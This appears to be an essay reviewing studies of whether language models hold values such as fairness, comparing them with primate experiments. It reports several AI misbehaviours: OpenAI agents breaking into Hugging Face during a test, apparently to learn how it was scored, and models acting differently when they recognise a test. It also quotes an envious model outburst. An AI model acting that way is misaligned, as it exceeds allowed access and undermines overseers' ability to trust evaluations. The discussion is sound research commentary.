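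In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, Birch contrasts language models with mice. If a mouse behaves as though it has feelings, nobody has to worry that it knows everything about what humans find persuasive. Capuchins are mostly in the same position. A captive monkey may have learned that making a fuss gets results, but it hasn't learned from human writing about morality.

A model trained on human writing would probably call an unfair division unfair whether or not it held any moral beliefs, so its answer is very weak evidence that it does.

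This doesn't show that language models have no moral beliefs. Learning words from others can't be the whole problem, because a child also picks up "it's not fair" from adults, who praise her when she shares. But we know much more about the child. She is the same kind of creature as the adults who taught her, and her words connect to other things she does, such as crying over half a cookie or giving up four sweets. Researchers therefore need to find out whether a model's words connect to anything else.

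### Telling competence from imitation

In 2026, Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a roadmap in Nature for testing whether an AI system holds values. UAB Reporter (2026) describes it in an interview with Joshua May, a philosopher in the group. The group distinguishes moral performance, giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving such answers because of morally relevant considerations. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they start from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between what speakers know about their language and how they use it on a particular occasion.

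*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. Standard moral dilemmas are a poor test for it because the dilemmas, the experts' answers and the commentary were probably in the model's training data, so the model could answer well by repeating them.

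Haas and colleagues therefore want to test models with questions they haven't seen, to make it harder for them to produce the answers people want to hear. One example is a case of artificial insemination that makes a man both father and half-brother to the same child. Few people have written about such a family, so a model can't easily repeat somebody else's verdict. If it relies on resemblance to familiar cases, it might condemn the arrangement as incest, even though the usual objections to incest may not apply.

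They also suggest changing details of a question to see whether the answer changes when it should. As May points out, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but fine as part of a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Similarly, a model that understood fairness might change its verdict on the cucumber if the other monkey had worked twice as long, but not if the monkeys had different names.

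Current models' answers often change with details that shouldn't matter. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same questions, depending on whether they wrote a short answer or chose from a list.

A model's answers are harder to interpret when they vary between users. Moral views differ across cultures, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints. If it tells one person that leaving everything to the eldest son is unfair and tells another that it is proper, it may be adapting sensibly to its audience, or it may have no view of its own. Haas and colleagues suggest a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures, and don't think a cleverer question can solve the problem.

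Most existing tests are much cruder than those the roadmap recommends. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 evaluations, which mostly check a model's verdicts on carefully chosen cases.

Even a model that passed every test in the roadmap might not care about fairness, just as a wine merchant who doesn't drink can learn to tell good wine from bad by listening to customers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* argues that current models lack moral competence if the term requires motivation and concern for others. But claim 4 requires a judgement, and a person can judge something wrong without being much moved by it. A model that responded to all the relevant reasons and ignored the irrelevant ones would be much closer to meeting that claim than any monkey that has refused cucumber. May doesn't think any current system has moral competence, but he thinks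 future ones might.

### Which would you prefer?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have values by making them choose between two outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They used 500 outcomes and 23 models, and told each model to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as undecided.

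They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. In their model, the utility of each outcome $x$ varies from one occasion to the next around an average $\mu_x$, with variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability that the language model prefers $x$ to $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ turns a distance on a bell curve into a probability. If the two averages are equal, the probability is 50%. If the difference between them equals the whole denominator, square root included, it is 84%.

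The larger the language model, the better this formula predicted its choices. Larger models also made fewer circular choices, such as preferring a parrot to a holiday, a holiday to a bicycle and a bicycle to a parrot. Two of the eight possible ways to choose within three pairs are circular, so an agent that chose at random would make circular choices 25% of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time.

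Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. Their results are evidence that the models' answers aren't haphazard. But consistent answers aren't enough to show that a model holds values, since a novelist who isn't a miser could answer all 500 questions as a miser would without contradicting herself.

Some of the values they report are disturbing. They calculate, for instance, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When asked outright, they note, the same model may deny valuing one country's people more than another's. To get these exchange rates, they fit the utility of $N$ lives in each country to a curve, $a \ln N + b$. If $a$ is the same for both countries, the number of American lives worth one Japanese life is

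$$N = e^{(b_{\text{Japan}} - b_{\text{US}})/a}$$

This number is 10 if the difference between the two values of $b$ is about $2.3a$. That may be because the difference is large, meaning that nationality strongly affects the model's choices, or because $a$ is small, meaning that its choices hardly depend on whether one person dies or ten. Suppose the difference is only 0.1 (an invented figure). If $a$ is 1, one Japanese life is worth 1.1 American ones, but if $a$ is 0.05, it is worth 7.4. So a tiny preference can make a model look very prejudiced if its choices depend little on the number of deaths.

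Forcing a choice also leaves no way to record indifference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the high-level findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when they allowed indifference as an answer.

They mainly studied whether models share the values of particular cultures. In one experiment, they gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or required the model to reply with only a number. Both changes significantly altered every model's answers, although neither affects what the question means.

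To measure these changes, Khan and colleagues converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1. The typical difference between countries was 0.114, about a third of a step on a four-point scale. Changing the format often had a larger effect. Simply reversing the order of the options could therefore lead a researcher to think that a model holds the values of one country rather than another.

These results are compatible with the consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found, because their study averaged over both orders, and an average can be stable even if the individual answers aren't. But in a real decision, a model gets the options described in one particular way, so its average preference may be a poor guide to what it will do.

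### When the choice costs something

*Utility Engineering* measured stated preferences, because the models never received the outcomes they chose. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) shows how much models' choices can change when they have to give something up. Researchers put models into groups with arbitrary labels and asked them to allocate points. The models strongly favoured their own group when they could give points without forgoing any themselves. When they had to forgo points in order to give them, the label alone produced only about two points of favouritism out of ten.

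It isn't clear, though, what a model loses when it gives up a point. A monkey that throws away its cucumber loses food, and a child who refuses a Skittle doesn't get to eat it. A model can't spend its points, and they matter to it only if it cares about doing well at the task described in the prompt. Giving up points can therefore show how strongly a model wants something else only if we already know that it wants the points.

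This is a problem for *Outraged AI* (2025), in which language models could punish unfairness to someone else. A "dictator" divided 30 points between itself and a receiver. A bystander could then give up some of its own 10 points (0 to 9, depending on the round) to reduce the dictator's earnings to zero. The models gave less weight than people did to losing these points.

Chimpanzees did not punish thieves who robbed others, but if they had given something up to do so, many researchers would have taken it as strong evidence of a norm. The same behaviour is weaker evidence in a language model, because its training data probably includes much of the economics and psychology literature on people who pay to punish unfair players in dictator games. If the model gives up only points, punishing may also involve little sacrifice.

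Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, looked for envy in eight models. In a typical round, a model chose between options that gave points to itself and to another model:

| Option | Own points | Other model's points | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 |

A model that maximises its own points should choose A, and one that maximises its lead should choose D. Choosing A could reflect either selfishness or a preference for equality, because A also has the smallest gap between the two models' points. Mistral's model cooperated consistently, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick moved towards options that made the other model lose many points, even when it lost points itself.

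Some of the researchers' interpretations are hard to follow. They say that every option in another set leaves the same gap between the two models, but claim that two models maximised their lead there while giving ethical explanations for their choices. If every option leaves the same gap, no option can produce a larger lead than the others.

The models' reports are even more confusing than their choices. Ramamoorthy and colleagues write that the models mostly deny such behaviour when asked directly. But when the researchers adapted a human envy questionnaire to ask about rival models, average ratings ranged from 4.73 to 6.73 out of 7. Asked to imagine that GPT-5-mini was more intelligent than itself, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote, "The audacity of a lesser model surpassing me is infuriating." The researchers had asked for a brief reflection from a model that a rival had outdone, so this may be role-play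 rather than a confession. As they acknowledge, models may describe emotions that they don't have.

Sometimes a model's stated reasoning makes its choices look less admirable. In *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had models play the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), some models kept as much as they could and accepted tiny offers, while some rejected low offers, as people do. Others offered considerably more than half, which looked altruistic, but their reasoning cited worry about refusal. If that was the real reason, these models were being cautious rather than kind, though the worry is odd, since an offer of half is normally accepted.

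Numbers can't replace this kind of evidence. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) fits Fehr and Schmidt's model of fairness to choices by Google's Gemma in the same game. Gemma accepted any positive offer, but the estimated alpha, which measures how much it minds having less, was 0.454. On Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player with that alpha should refuse any share below

$$\frac{0.454}{1 + 2 \times 0.454} \approx 0.24$$

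So the estimate doesn't match Gemma's choices. The estimated beta, which measures aversion to having more than others, was higher, at 0.542. The researchers conclude that Gemma is more averse to inequality than people, in its own way, but that is hard to rely on when the other estimate doesn't fit.

Other studies compare models' moral judgements with their choices or with other judgements. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), models made risky decisions in pairs and judged how responsible each partner was for the outcome. People's judgements of responsibility predicted whether they would compromise, but the models' didn't. The models were more likely to compromise when doing so raised their own rewards. Nunes and colleagues (2024), discussed in MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, found that the general values models endorsed barely correlated with their judgements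 about concrete cases.

Neither result shows that the models lack values, because people don't always live up to their principles either. But a child who endorses equal sharing and then keeps the bigger share obviously does so because she wants the sweets. If nothing similar explains why a model's choices depart from its stated values, the mismatch suggests that its words and choices come from separate habits.

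In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung directly compare a model's reports about its preferences with the choices it makes when those choices have drawbacks. They draw partly on animal welfare science, which tests how strongly an animal wants something by making it balance competing needs. Agreement between reports and choices would be better evidence than either alone.

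But the gaming problem affects choices too. A model that has just said it loves philosophy may choose to discuss philosophy because a character who said that would do so. Asking the model what it likes in one conversation and offering it the choice in another would remove the most obvious link between the two, but the same training would still have shaped both responses.

### Unequal pay for AI workers

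*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* is the closest equivalent of the capuchin experiment. Researchers told a model that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had it summarise a technical document. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Some agents learned afterwards that everyone had received the same credits. Others learned that the credits were unequal because of performance, because of a coin flip, or because the system gave more to a worker operated by humans. The researchers also varied whether the manager was friendly or curt, and whether low performers might be replaced. Half of the agents got quick approval for their work, while the rest had to revise good summaries five or six times without explanation. There were 32 combinations, which would mean 115 sessions for each if the researchers divided the sessions evenly.

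Every agent then answered a survey about politics and work. Neither pay nor the manager's manner affected the answers much, but agents that had gone through the pointless revisions were more likely to question whether the system was legitimate and to agree that society needed radical restructuring.

This was a shift of only 2% to 5% on a scale from 1 to 7, but for Claude it was 0.6 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. If Claude's shift was about 0.3 points, the standard deviation was only about half a point. A small shift can be large in standard deviations if a model gives nearly the same answers every time.

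The agents' apparent indifference to unequal pay doesn't show that they have no objection to it. They learned about their pay after finishing the work and had no chance to refuse, so the experiment tested only whether pay affected their stated opinions. The credits probably meant even less to them than a fraction of a yen did to the people who kept clicking while someone else earned twice as much. Many people also consider a coin flip a fair way to decide who gets more, although the researchers chose it as a case of inequality that merit couldn't justify.

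Only the revisions changed the agents' answers. If the agents were just echoing human complaints, we might expect unfair pay to have had an effect too, since people have written at least as much about it as about managers who send work back without explanation. But the revisions may have been a stronger cue, because they filled much of the conversation, while pay came up only once, at the end.

The researchers also asked some agents to write a note for a future version of themselves. New agents that received notes from overworked ones became more critical of the system too, even though their own work was easy. The notes rarely mentioned politics. This looks like one worker passing a grievance to another, but the new agents may only have been continuing a story that began with a bad job.

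Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and the researchers saw clear signs in some agents' writing that those agents knew they were being studied.

### Rerunning, retraining and looking inside

Researchers can put a language model in the same situation as often as they like, and it will have no memory of earlier tests, which would be impossible with a capuchin. In the macaque experiment, nobody could separate the effect of the conditions' order from differences between the monkeys. With a model, researchers can run both orders from an identical starting point.

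This makes it much easier to find what causes a particular model's answers, but it doesn't increase the number of models tested. The 3,680 sessions of unequal pay came from three models, just as 250 chances to trade in 2003 came from five capuchins. The sessions reveal a lot about those three models and much less about AI systems in general.

Researchers also know how developers trained some systems, down to the exact reward. The learning agents in *Fairness over Equality* (2026) play games in groups, and one way of training them builds inequity aversion into the reward. For agent $i$ in a group of $N$, the reward becomes

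$$\hat{r}_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j - e_i,\, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i - e_j,\, 0)$$

Here $r_i$ is what the agent has just earned, and each $e$ is a running total in which older rewards count for less. The formula is Fehr and Schmidt's with these totals in place of single payoffs, so an agent loses reward whenever its total is below or above another agent's.

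A programmer wrote the reward formula for these agents, so nobody has to infer from their refusals whether inequality lowers their reward. But the agents in CoinRun also had a known reward, for reaching a coin, and they learned to go right instead. An agent that loses reward whenever it has less than its neighbours might learn to avoid inequality, or it might learn to avoid the part of the map where its richest neighbour usually is. The training record makes some hypotheses about what an agent values much more likely, but experimenters still have to test them.

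There is no such formula for fairness with a language model, but developers can change the text it is trained on. If a model objected to unequal shares even though its training text contained no complaints about unfair treatment, the gaming problem would be much less serious, because the model would have had nothing to copy. But it would be very hard to remove fairness from the training text, since it appears in writing as varied as Cinderella and football reports.

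Researchers can also look for values inside the model. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes, simple formulas that predict an outcome's utility from the numbers inside the model as it processes that outcome. The probes were more accurate in larger models, where they approached the accuracy of utilities fitted directly to the models' choices. Neuroscientists have found signals of utility in other species too, but they can't record every neuron in a monkey's brain.

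The probe shows that the model contains the information, but not that the model uses it to choose. To show that an internal state works as a value, researchers have to change the state and test whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. If they strengthen a state that seems to represent the unfairness of a division, the model should object more to unfair divisions and give up more to prevent them, without also objecting more to things that are unpleasant but not unfair.

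Mazeika and colleagues used a less precise method, retraining a model so that its preferences matched those of a citizens' assembly. They report that this reduced the model's political bias and that the effect carried over to new scenarios. This suggests the model had learned more than a list of answers, but retraining changes many things at once, so the result doesn't show which internal state mattered.

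A model also leaves a record of what it wrote while working. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used such records to try to infer why OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test. METR judged that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the test was scored.

### What would count as having a value?

Researchers might agree about everything a model does, says and contains, and still disagree about whether it has values.

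The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a view on which an agent's values are whatever best explains its behaviour. A job applicant who recites a company's values at his interview may be faking, but if he then behaves with integrity for forty years, even when nobody could catch him, it would be strange to insist that he was only imitating it. On this view, a model would value fairness if it consistently objected to unfair divisions, however they were worded and even when objecting left it worse off, regardless of where it had learned to object.

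The evidence that AI systems hold values of this kind is mixed so far. A utility function predicts many of the larger models' choices well, but the order of the options sometimes explains an answer better than any value does. Different combinations of beliefs, values and mistakes can also explain the same choices, so inferring values from choices requires some account of what makes one explanation the best. Language helps because a model's answers can include reasons, replies to objections and statements about whether a rule applies to the model itself. This gives researchers more ways than they have with a monkey to tell a judgement from a mere dislike.

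Other philosophers think that holding values requires certain internal representations. On this view, a machine that only looked up a stored answer to every possible question about fairness would not value fairness, even if its behaviour were impeccable. To value fairness, a model must have an internal state that represents unfairness, responds to the reasons that make a division unfair, and influences what the model does. Probes can help to find such a state, and altering it can show whether it affects the model's behaviour in the right way.

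It is hard to say what role a representation must play in an AI system to count as a value without setting a standard that people would fail. Nobody has found the state in a human brain that represents the unfairness of a bonus, but we don't doubt that people think some bonuses are unfair. Human values also change with mood and wording, so we can't require the representation to be perfectly stable. Presumably, the same representation has to be at work when the model condemns an unfair employer, divides a budget and decides whether to pay to punish the dictator in a dictator game. If each of these depended on a different part of the model, there would be little reason to call any of them its view about fairness.

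Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, suggests thinking of a language model as playing a character. In his example, a model replies that it has thought of an object for a game of twenty questions. It can answer every question consistently, but if someone reruns its final reply several times, it may name a different object each time. Each object fits the earlier answers, so the model had not chosen one at the start. Similarly, a model might give a series of sensible answers about fairness without being committed to any view that would determine its next answer.

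*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* similarly suggests that the agents given pointless revisions may have taken on the persona of someone with a bad job and answered the survey as that person would. This would also explain Gemini's outburst about a lesser model.

Calling a language model's values an act may wrongly suggest that it has other, real values. An actor who plays a miser may be generous offstage, but it isn't clear that a language model has anything comparable behind its characters. If developers train a model to play the same helpful assistant in nearly every conversation, that character's values will determine most of what the model does.

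Researchers could test whether a model's objection to unfairness belongs only to its assistant character by telling the model to play a miser and then asking it to judge an unfair division. If the objection disappears from its words, its choices that require a sacrifice, and its internal states, it belonged only to the assistant character. If the model defends the division as a miser would, but the internal state that represents unfairness stays active and still affects its choices outside the role, the model is more like an actress who keeps her own values while playing a part.
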